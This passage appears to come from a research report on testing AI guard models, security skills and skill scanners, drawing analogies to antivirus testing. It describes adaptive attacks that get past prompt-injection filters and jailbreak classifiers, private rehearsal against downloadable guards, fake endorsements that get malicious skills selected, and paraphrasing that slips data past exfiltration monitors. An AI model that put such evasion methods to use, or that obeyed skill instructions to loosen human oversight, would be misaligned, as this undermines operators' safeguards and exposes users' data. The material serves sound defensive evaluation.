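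More engines also mean more false alarms if any one of them can block a file. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged. When one detection was enough to block a file, the service caught 97.7% of the year's malware but blocked all 12 harmless files. When four engines had to agree, it caught 93.9% and blocked none of the 12. Requiring four detections looks like a good tradeoff, though 12 files are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

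Products from different companies may not be independent, so a customer who buys two may get less variety than the brand names suggest. Ten of the 20 products in AV-Comparatives' March test use an engine made by Avast, Avira or Bitdefender. Norton, for example, uses Avast's engine and has the same scores as Avast. AV-Comparatives also complains that vendors increasingly flag a file just because other vendors do, which can spread one vendor's false alarm to several products.

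### Which malware goes into the test

A detection rate depends heavily on the samples used in the test. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues write that test collections are often too small, unsuitable or unchecked, which can bias the results even if nobody intends it. A collection may contain broken files that could never infect anything, or hundreds of copies of one easily detected program. *AV Testing Exposed*, a critique from the antivirus firm ESET, calls detection one of the "most commonly tested and mis-tested features" of antivirus software.

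One attempt to fix this was the WildList, started in 1993 as a shared list of malware that security professionals had seen infecting real computers and had confirmed as malicious. Testers used it as a minimum standard. In Virus Bulletin (2011), one product failed with 373 WildList misses and 19 false alarms, and another failed because of a single false alarm. But the list was updated only monthly, so it could lag behind the malware in circulation. In 2013 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) created the Real Time Threat List to give testers more up-to-date information.

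These lists made samples more realistic, but testers still have to make choices that affect the scores. For its March 2026 test, AV-Comparatives chose recent and widespread malware, grouped similar variants so that no family dominated, and made the test harder by removing some samples that every product had detected. However, it stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest samples.

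AVLab uses fresher samples, from web addresses that are still active, but it first runs each file and rejects any that shows no malicious activity. A tester needs a check like this to avoid counting harmless files as malware. It also excludes malware that stays inactive in AVLab's test environment.

Bridges and colleagues instead tried to match the mix of file types submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. A little over half of their malicious files were ordinary programs, and the rest included web pages, PDFs, images and text files. One product caught 79% of the malicious programs but none of the malicious PDFs or web pages, so its overall detection rate was 45%. The six products designed for individual computers had overall detection rates between 45% and 65%.

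File types explain only part of the gap between these results and the 99% scores, because even on programs the six products caught just 59% to 86%. Scoring may be another reason, since Bridges and colleagues required an alert, while AV-Comparatives checks whether the malware changed the system. Bridges and colleagues also say that the samples in some industry tests are so easy to detect that the tests can't distinguish good products from bad ones.

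The researchers' own test also makes the products look more precise than they would be in real use, because half of its files were malicious. In the test, about 99% of the alerts from the least precise of the six products were genuine. The researchers estimate that a real computer encounters 50,000 files a year, of which 1.16% are malicious. At that rate, the same product would raise about 260 genuine alerts and 193 false ones a year, so the base-rate problem would reduce the genuine share of its alerts to 57%.

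No choice of samples can show how users affect protection, which is why Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues also ran a field trial in Montreal.

### Rehearsing in private

Anyone can buy an antivirus product, and several are free. A malware author can therefore test a new program against the product and keep revising the program until it is no longer detected, without the vendor seeing the failed versions.

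A high score on known samples is therefore a poor guide to the risk from such an attacker. A product may stop 99.9% of the samples in a test, but that figure covers only the malware in the collection. If an attacker releases a program only after confirming that the product misses it, the product will probably miss it on the day of release, whether its test score was 99.9% or 90%.

A better product may still force the author to make more revisions. If each revision independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the author would need 1,000 attempts on average. Making those attempts against a product in use would produce hundreds of alerts that could warn the defender. The author can avoid these alerts by testing in private, which takes only time and computing power.

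Cloud lookup makes it less reliable for malware authors to test their programs privately against a scanner. Testing offline doesn't show whether the cloud lookup would flag the program, and testing online may reveal the program to the vendor. But an author can still test against most of a scanner's detection ability without contacting the vendor. In AV-Comparatives' March test, the average product flagged 91.2% of samples offline and 96.8% online.

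Vendors can also update their products after the release. This works best against malware that spreads widely, because someone is likely to notice it and send in a sample. Malware written to attack one company may go unreported for much longer. Public tests provide little evidence about this case. AV-Comparatives warns that a 100% score means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test. Some laboratories do include targeted attacks, but AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) says that those in one recent test used "well established techniques".

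Retrospective tests come closer, because the writers of malware released just after the freeze could have tried it against the same version that the lab tested. They may not have done this for every product, though. A little-known product might score well partly because few malware writers tried to evade it, and it would then do worse if it became popular.

Attackers can rehearse against a guard model that anyone can download, or an action checker with public rules, such as Norton's, at least as easily as against antivirus software. Testing these guards on a fixed set of old attacks would also overstate their protection, so experiments that let the attacker adapt to the guard are more informative.

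## Experiments on guard models for agents

Many guard models detect most of the attacks in a fixed test set, but attackers who can adapt get past nearly all of these models. The main exception is a series of guards that Anthropic built for its own models, which held up fairly well through thousands of hours of attacks. Anthropic had several advantages that companies selling separate guards may lack.

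### Training and scoring a guard model

Developers make most guard models by collecting texts, labelling each one safe or unsafe, and training an existing language model further until its answers match the labels.

Developers can also generate the examples. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard trained this way to judge everything an agent did during a task. For each example, the researchers chose a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a type of harm. Language models then wrote out a whole task with simulated tool calls, in which the agent either handled the risk safely or failed to. This produced more than 100,000 examples, and about 52% of what the models wrote passed quality checks. The researchers used the results to train guards with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

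The main measures of a guard are its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the delay it adds. A guard usually scores each text and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little on its own. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) therefore compares guards at the threshold where each flags 1% of harmless texts. Other tests report precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, which rises as the test includes more attacks.

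A fixed attack set contains attacks written before the test, often before the guard existed. Running it takes little effort, and every guard faces the same attacks, but a guard's developer may have trained it on those attacks or very similar ones. When the attacker adapts to the guard, the result depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts, so a low attack success rate could mean either a strong guard or a weak attacker.

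### Tests with fixed attacks

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten open guard models on prompt injections hidden in emails and tables, taken from a public benchmark called BIPIA. A guard called PIGuard did best, detecting 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables. Some of the others varied a lot between the two. Sentinel, for example, detected 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables.

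The published precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, although Mozilla.ai concluded that it was also permissive enough to let them through. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset and weren't emails or tables, so a guard might have scored well partly by recognising the format.

In a separate test, two general-purpose models judged whether an agent had made the right tool call. One caught 32% of the faulty calls and the other only 4%. The weaker model caught 52% when its instructions included examples, but its verdicts on the same calls often changed between runs. The faulty calls were ordinary, undisguised mistakes.

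Liu found that PIGuard also scored high because its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu ran PIGuard and 14 other guards on the output of an agent's tools, which is the text a guard has to check in practice. With false alarms at 1%, PIGuard detected 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to services such as email, a bank account and travel bookings.

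This comparison used only BIPIA attacks that were missing from PIGuard's training data, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them. Its training on the same kinds of emails and tables probably helped. Its training data also included most of the attacks from another benchmark, but as short prompts. When Liu put that benchmark's attacks inside tool output, PIGuard detected 52% of the ones in its training data and 56% of the others.

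Horizon-Labs was the best guard on agent tasks. Its developers had trained it on tool output with planted instructions, though Liu found none of the test attacks in the training data. The guard detected 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents. So some newer guards are much better at detecting injections than older ones, but a buyer can't learn this from a test that doesn't resemble the agent's work. Antivirus scores similarly depend on the choice of malware.

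*AgentDoG* also reports that guards do badly on material unlike their training data. The test set contained 500 simulated tasks, and the agent did something unsafe in half of them. Llama Guard 3 and 4, which Meta designed to check conversations, detected 7% and 16% of the unsafe tasks. Google's ShieldGemma models detected about 3%. The best AgentDoG model detected 96% but also flagged 10% of the safe tasks. At those rates, if 1 task in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be genuine.

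The researchers generated this test set with the same method as their training data, but with different tools. On ASSE-Safety, a test set from another group, the same AgentDoG model detected only 77% of the unsafe tasks. The comparison is good evidence that chat guards are a poor fit for agents, but weaker evidence of how well AgentDoG would do elsewhere, and it included no adaptive attacker.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, against products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, with a detection rate of 96.5%. It correctly passed 90.4% of the harmless cases, which means it flagged nearly one in ten. The ranking is weak evidence, because the company had an interest in the result. The false-alarm rate is more informative, since the company had no reason to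 overstate it, but it could be lower in ordinary use if the test cases were unusually tricky.

### Tests with attackers who can adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve. The study, by researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

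Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model's maker has blocked.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
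| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign is a typical case. Its developers reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time.

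The separate filters are guard models. These are their results in AgentDojo when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Filter | Tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attackers | Median attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
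| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it stopped very few attacks. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks and 29% of the adaptive ones, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. Liu's measurements suggest that false alarms contributed to this drop. At its standard threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, which would be enough to stop 60% of the tasks. PIGuard may therefore have blocked so many attacks partly because it flags so many tool outputs, whether or not they are harmful.

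Switching the agent's model to GPT-5 Mini, with no filter, lowered adaptive attackers' success rate from 100% to 75%. This helped more than three of the four filters did. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini left the rate at 75%.

The filters made attackers work harder. The median number of attempts rose from 13 with no filter to 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But 46 attempts is very few for an automated attacker, and anyone with a copy of the guard can make those attempts in private, as malware authors do when they test their malware against antivirus software.

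Real attackers might get less feedback than the automated attackers in this experiment, which received the filter's verdict and its confidence after each attempt. A vendor that runs a guard on its own servers could hide the confidence. But the automated attackers were not the strongest available. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In each of the 29 cases that both groups attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the automated attackers succeeded in 69% of them.

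*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at that year's ICML conference, measured how much repeated attempts matter. It set AI attackers against three AI models in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or assessing a vendor. The defending models had no add-on guards. In each of 945 contests, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

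In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 1% of contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A one-round test would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure.

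Most of this increase seems to come from learning rather than luck. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts per contest. Attackers that could remember their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. Memory also helped the defender, at least when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. When it could remember earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31%.

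Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph instructing the model to trust the original task over later additions. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios but did not change in the one about protecting a password.

These success rates are much lower than those in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The number of attempts is only part of the reason. Both groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Nasr's attackers typically needed only 13 attempts to succeed against it when it had no filter. The scenarios and the attackers' methods also differed, so neither study's success rates are a good estimate of the risk to a particular company.

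Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six guard products in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) and evaded detection in up to 100% of attempts. Action checkers can also fail. The security firm Adversa AI surveyed 11 open-source agents and found that the command filters of all but one could be bypassed, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### The cost of false alarms and delay

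One false alarm can stop a whole task. For example, PIGuard flagged a message that merely confirmed a password change. AgentDojo tasks produce three or four tool outputs on average, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the agent. Liu found that a Protect AI detector flagged 30% of harmless outputs, which would stop 69% of the tasks.

False-alarm rates varied widely between the guards. JasperLS flagged 79% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 93% in τ-bench, while Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 each flagged less than 1% in both. A guard with few false alarms in one environment usually had few in the other, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary emails and web pages didn't predict its rate in these environments well. A company can measure a guard's false-alarm rate before buying it by running it on harmless tool outputs from the company's own agent.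 This test requires no attacks, so its result, unlike a detection rate, doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

*WARD* (2026) reports a similar range for agents that browse the web. Two versions of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, had false-alarm rates of 7% and 13% and reduced the agent's performance by 6% and 8%. WARD's developers measured a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% for their own guard, with almost no loss of performance.

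Delays vary even more. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a test of NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit, around a model that searched security logs for attacks. Detection rose from 25% to 94.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because the guarded system made three calls to a language model, one after another. The test ran on a single Apple computer, so a data centre would probably be faster.

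A small guard model can be fast enough that no user would notice the delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds per check for the guard of that name, although the same model took 32.75 milliseconds with different settings. At those speeds, checking 50 tool calls would add 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in total. A 14-second check on each call would add almost 12 minutes.

### Constitutional Classifiers

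The strongest evidence for guard models comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained them. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate examples of each. They then varied the examples, for instance by translating them, and added automatically generated attacks. One classifier checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

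To test a prototype, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got adequate answers to all ten questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with far fewer refusals and tested it with automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor.

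| | Prototype (2025) | Improved version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Automated attacks, including kinds absent from training | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts by human attackers |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the guard | 0.05% |
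| Added computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% | About 1% |

The long human test and the low refusal rate in 2025 therefore come from different versions. Later tests of the first generation found more weaknesses. In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reports that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. Anthropic has since said that its bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak. In tests of a first-generation system, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of the 13 worked on every question.

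Many of the weaknesses arose because the first generation classified questions and answers separately. The successor classifies each question together with its answer. It takes little compute to run because a lightweight first stage monitors the internal activity of the model it protects and passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

The successor is probably harder to break than the first generation, but the test doesn't prove it. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Experts could also find them for the final version.

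The guard's 0.05% refusal rate is more clearly good. It includes refusals of harmful requests, so the false-alarm rate must be lower. But the improvement over the first generation may be smaller than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the earlier system.

Even so, human attackers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while automated attackers typically needed 46 attempts to get past PIGuard. The two experiments define success very differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

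### Which conditions helped

No experiment has varied Anthropic's conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. At least four probably helped, and a guard bought separately has only some of those.

The first is a narrow subject. Few people ask detailed questions about making weapons, so a guard can be strict about them without bothering many users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, where harmless and harmful requests are more alike. A general agent guard has a much wider subject, since almost any email, payment or file change could be legitimate or hostile. A company could narrow the subject by guarding an agent that does only one job.

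Anthropic also hosts both the model and the guard, so attackers can't download either one and practise in private. Many separate guards, including PIGuard and Prompt Guard, are open models that anyone can download. The contests run by Jain and colleagues give a rough idea of how much having a copy helps. Replays of successful attacks worked 67% of the time against the same model, compared with 12% against a different one. If guards behave similarly, an attacker gains a lot from knowing which guard a company uses and practising on a copy of it.

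Hosting a guard model is not enough by itself to stop attackers. Nasr and colleagues reached a success rate of about 90% against Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, because they could keep trying and see the results. An attacker who can buy an account with a hosted guard may be able to do the same unless the vendor notices.

This makes logging important. Anthropic can record attempts against its models, look for patterns and suspend accounts. The vendor of a hosted guard can also record attempts, but a guard that runs entirely on the customer's computer may report nothing to the vendor. Logs are less useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the hostile text arrives through the victim's account and the vendor has no attacker's account to suspend. To spot one attack across many customers, the vendor would need to collect text from their agents, some of which will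 be confidential.

Frequent retraining is easier for a separate vendor to match. Anthropic studied successful attacks on its first generation and changed the design in response. Antivirus firms have updated their products this way for decades, and a guard vendor can too. But a downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it. Liu chose many of the study's guards from the most-downloaded models on the site Hugging Face, and two of the fifteen date from 2023.

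The successor's low-compute first stage also depends on access to the protected model's internal activity, which outside vendors usually lack. A vendor could get this access for an open model but not for a commercial one that runs on another company's servers. The maker of an agent is in a better position, as Anthropic is with the Auto Mode of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Finally, Anthropic set its attackers a harder goal than most attackers of agents have. They needed a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to a series of questions because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps. An attack that got a good answer to only one question did not count as a serious vulnerability, whereas stealing a developer's access keys through an agent takes only one success.

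## Experiments on security skills and skill scanners

In the main experiment on security skills, one general skill cut successful attacks on coding agents by about a third. The attackers did not adapt to the skill, so the result probably overstates its protection. Skill scanners address a different danger, that users may install malicious skills. Their results agree so rarely that a single scanner's result is weak evidence.

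### How a skill reaches the model

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and other files. At first, an agent normally loads only the name and description of each installed skill. Its model loads the full instructions when a task seems to match the description.

This saves space but is a poor way to deliver security instructions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILLSHIELD* that a hostile request could influence the model before it loads the security skill, or persuade it not to load the skill. They therefore put their whole skill in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives with every call.

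Even there, the skill enforces nothing. Unlike an action checker, it can't stop a forbidden command that the model proposes anyway.

Other skills may also contradict the security skill. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills and estimate that about one in 17 contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, such as one to proceed without asking. About 70% of these instructions apply in all circumstances. The study did not measure whether agents obey them. Some safety checks exist only as instructions, and another instruction can cancel them. Checks built into the agent's software are harder to remove, though a skill can still instruct the agent to use a setting that skips them.

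### SkillShield

SkillShield writes security skills automatically, in one of two ways. In the first, a language model reads known attacks and notes a specific check that would have blocked each one, such as a rule about certain files or commands. In the second, it reads records of an unprotected agent complying with harmful requests and notes what should have revealed the harmful intent. The model then merges its notes into a document of at most 10,000 characters.

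Wu and colleagues tested the skills on RedCode, a benchmark that measures whether coding agents run harmful commands and whether they write malware. It covers 27 classes of harmful command and eight families of malware. Half of the examples went into writing the skills and the other half into testing them. The researchers compared skills of different breadth, all with the same length limit. These are averages over six AI models, for skills written from known attacks:

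| Defence | Attack success when running commands | Severity of malware written (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| One general skill | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| A skill for a group of related threats | 36.2% | Not tested |
| A skill for one threat known beforehand | 14.5% | 0.42 |

A language model scored severity by how functional and harmful the code was. Skills written from recorded failures did somewhat better against harmful commands, with attack success rates of 40.1%, 35.4% and 10.1%.

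The general skill did about as well as Llama Guard 3 against harmful commands, and better against malware, without the expense of running a second model. But Llama Guard 3 is a weak baseline, since it detected only 7% of the unsafe tasks in the *AgentDoG* tests.

The 14.5% figure is much more impressive, but it depends on the operator knowing which threat the agent will face. An operator might know this for a service that does one narrow job. A general coding agent could face any of the 27 classes, and choosing a skill for each request would require a detector, which would miss some threats and raise false alarms. Skills for groups of threats are a compromise for operators who know roughly what could go wrong.

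With the general skill written from failures, attacks on the model GPT-oss-120B succeeded 7.4% of the time, compared with an average of 46.7% on the other five models. Yet it refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests. In the other 92.5% of cases, it tried to comply and failed. The skill may have made this model worse at tasks in general, but Wu and colleagues did not measure whether agents could still complete harmless ones. In two other agent programs, where the researchers tested only single-threat skills, the same model refused more than 93% of harmful requests when it had skills written from failures, so its behaviour may depend a lot on the software around it.

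To measure refusals of harmless work, the researchers gave the models 731 descriptions of real software tasks. The general skill written from known attacks caused them to refuse 0.14% on safety grounds. Skills written from failures caused more refusals, and in the worst case one model refused 16.3% of the tasks. Most of these rates are low, but each model only had to respond once to a description. An agent that accepts a task may still get stuck later if the skill makes it avoid a command the task requires.

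### Attacks that SkillShield did not face

Wu and colleagues tested two fixed ways of disguising requests, neither adapted to the skills. One, which gave the model a persona and a hypothetical scenario, still weakened the protection. It raised attack success from 43.6% to 51.5% against the general skill and from 14.5% to 35.0% against the single-threat skills. Attack success against Llama Guard 3 hardly changed, at 43.2%. The other disguise was a weaker test because it made attacks less successful even on unprotected agents.

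An adaptive attacker would probably do better than either. The closest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded about 95% of the time or more against defences that changed the prompt. SkillShield's instructions are longer and more specific than those defences, which might help, but tests with fixed attacks can't show whether it does.

RedCode also doesn't measure how well the skills work against prompt injection, because its harmful instructions reach the agent as ordinary requests, not as text hidden in a bug report or web page. A skill in the system prompt is still there when the agent reads such text, so it could help, though Wu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

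### Comparison with a signature database

A broad skill has less room to cover each threat, but the length limit only partly explains why it protects less well. Wu and colleagues also joined the single-threat skills for each group end to end and cut the result to 10,000 characters. Attack success averaged 26.5% with these joined skills and 36.2% with the skills the language model had merged, so the merging had evidently removed useful details. Five of the six models had lower attack success with the joined skills, but with so few models the difference was not statistically significant.

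The advantage nearly disappeared under the persona disguise, where the rates were 46.6% and 47.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the copied rules depended on the wording of the original examples. Antivirus signatures have a similar weakness against altered malware.

The comparison fails when the defender tries to cover more threats. An antivirus firm can add a signature without weakening the existing ones, and its database can grow very large. Once a skill is full, any new rule has to replace or shorten an old one. An antivirus engine also enforces its signatures, while a skill relies on the model to follow its rules.

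However, a skill can help against threats that its rules don't mention. When the researchers left a class of threat out of the general skill, attacks of that class succeeded 43.9% of the time on the model DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 79.0% with no skill. In this respect a skill is more like a company's security advice to its staff than like a malware signature, which rarely helps against an unrelated family of malware.

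### Risks after a skill passes inspection

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) present SkillSec-Eval, a test framework that covers both the first inspection of a skill and what happens afterwards. They collected 327 harmless skills from a public marketplace and created the malicious ones themselves.

At the first inspection, a combination of fixed rules and a language model let through 7.9% of the malicious skills and rejected two of ten harmless ones. The 7.9% is at best approximate, because the test included only 35 malicious skills and 7.9% of 35 is not a whole number.

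Next, an agent has to find a suitable skill. The search system in the experiment returned the five closest matches for each of 440 queries. When attackers published several versions of a malicious skill with optimised descriptions, at least one reached the top five for 91.8% of the queries. A filter reduced this to 26.6%, but it also removed most of the harmless skills. The right harmless skill then appeared in the top five for 6.1% of queries, down from 40.9%.

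The agent's model then chooses one of the five. It chose a malicious skill with fake ratings or endorsements 45.6% of the time. Skills whose descriptions simply ordered the model to select them were chosen only 4.7% of the time, perhaps because developers already train models to resist such orders. Removing promotional language from the descriptions reduced the success rate of fake endorsements to 8.7%.

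When the skill ran, a monitor tracked sensitive data and tried to stop it from leaving. It blocked 200 of 250 attacks. In all 50 it missed, the model had paraphrased the data, and the monitor recognised only exact copies.

Finally, a harmless skill can become malicious in an update. A strict check caught all 100 malicious updates but also flagged 37 of 100 harmless ones. With a looser setting, it still caught all the malicious updates and flagged five harmless ones. This is promising, but Badhe and colleagues compared the settings on the same updates they used to measure the results, and no attacker tried to stay below the check's threshold.

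A skill can also change because someone else takes over its source. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces that linked to seven abandoned GitHub projects whose names an attacker could have registered again. The most popular of these had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to protect users and told the marketplaces. Antivirus software partly avoids this problem through on-access scanning, which checks a file when it is opened. A skill scanner would similarly need to check the version that the agent is about to load.

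### How common malicious skills are

Attackers have published many malicious skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reported in February that the firm Koi Security had examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It said 335 of the 341 seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% in the platform's first weeks.

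Other counts are much lower. *Technical Report* (2026), from the security firm Snyk, describes 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%), each confirmed by its behaviour. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

These shares differ by a factor of about 100, partly because the studies covered different marketplaces and periods and used different standards of proof. A single campaign can also raise the share a lot by uploading hundreds of copies. None of the figures is a good estimate of the risk to someone installing a popular skill today.

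### Why scanners disagree

Scanners flag many more skills than researchers have confirmed as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and marketplace. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, of which 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner but only 33 by all five.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found a similar pattern with the three scanners that ClawHub uses. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% had only one flag. Koc and colleagues, who work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for the chip company NVIDIA, explain this by what each scanner examines:

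- VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services on a skill's files, mainly to find known malware.
- Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords.
- SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, partly relies on a language model to judge what the instructions would let an agent do.

ClawHub's automated review combined these results with other information and labelled 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that the review labelled suspicious. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the scanners look for different problems. These figures don't show that any of the scanners is accurate, since the final labels were automated too.

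*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, a much looser standard than malice.

| Scanner | Concerning skills it flagged | Acceptable skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
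|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify exactly, not to the whole marketplace. Still, they are the best evidence here on the scanners' accuracy, and they suggest that a clean result from ClawHub's scanners is only weak evidence that a skill is safe.

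Combining skill scanners helps less than combining antivirus engines did, because the engines were all built to detect malicious files, while skill scanners check for different problems. A marketplace that blocks a skill when any one scanner flags it will block risky and poorly described skills along with malicious ones, but one that requires flags from several scanners will miss malware that only one of them was designed to find.

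A different approach is to give the scanner more information. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners both flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the GitHub project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about $24.

Most of the original flags were probably false alarms, but the study doesn't prove that 99.5% of them were. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. But even if 15% of the projects were malicious, a random sample of 18 would include no malicious ones about one time in 20. The language model also read only extracts from each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The comparison left out ClawHub, where many of the documented attacks took place, because its skills have no linked GitHub project.

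### A guard labelled malicious

Security skills may be especially likely to trigger false alarms, because they have to describe the behaviour they forbid. Sanko and Tian tested open-source scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on 400 instructions. In most configurations, between 23% and 29% of the flags were for instructions that tightened oversight, but the figure was 13% when Cisco's scanner used a language model. One NVIDIA rule flagged both "do not auto-approve" and instructions to approve actions automatically.

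The language model was not the main problem. When Sanko and Tian asked the same model directly whether an instruction loosened or tightened oversight, only 4% of its flags were on instructions that tightened oversight. It also found 61% of the loosening instructions, while the best single scanner found 46%.

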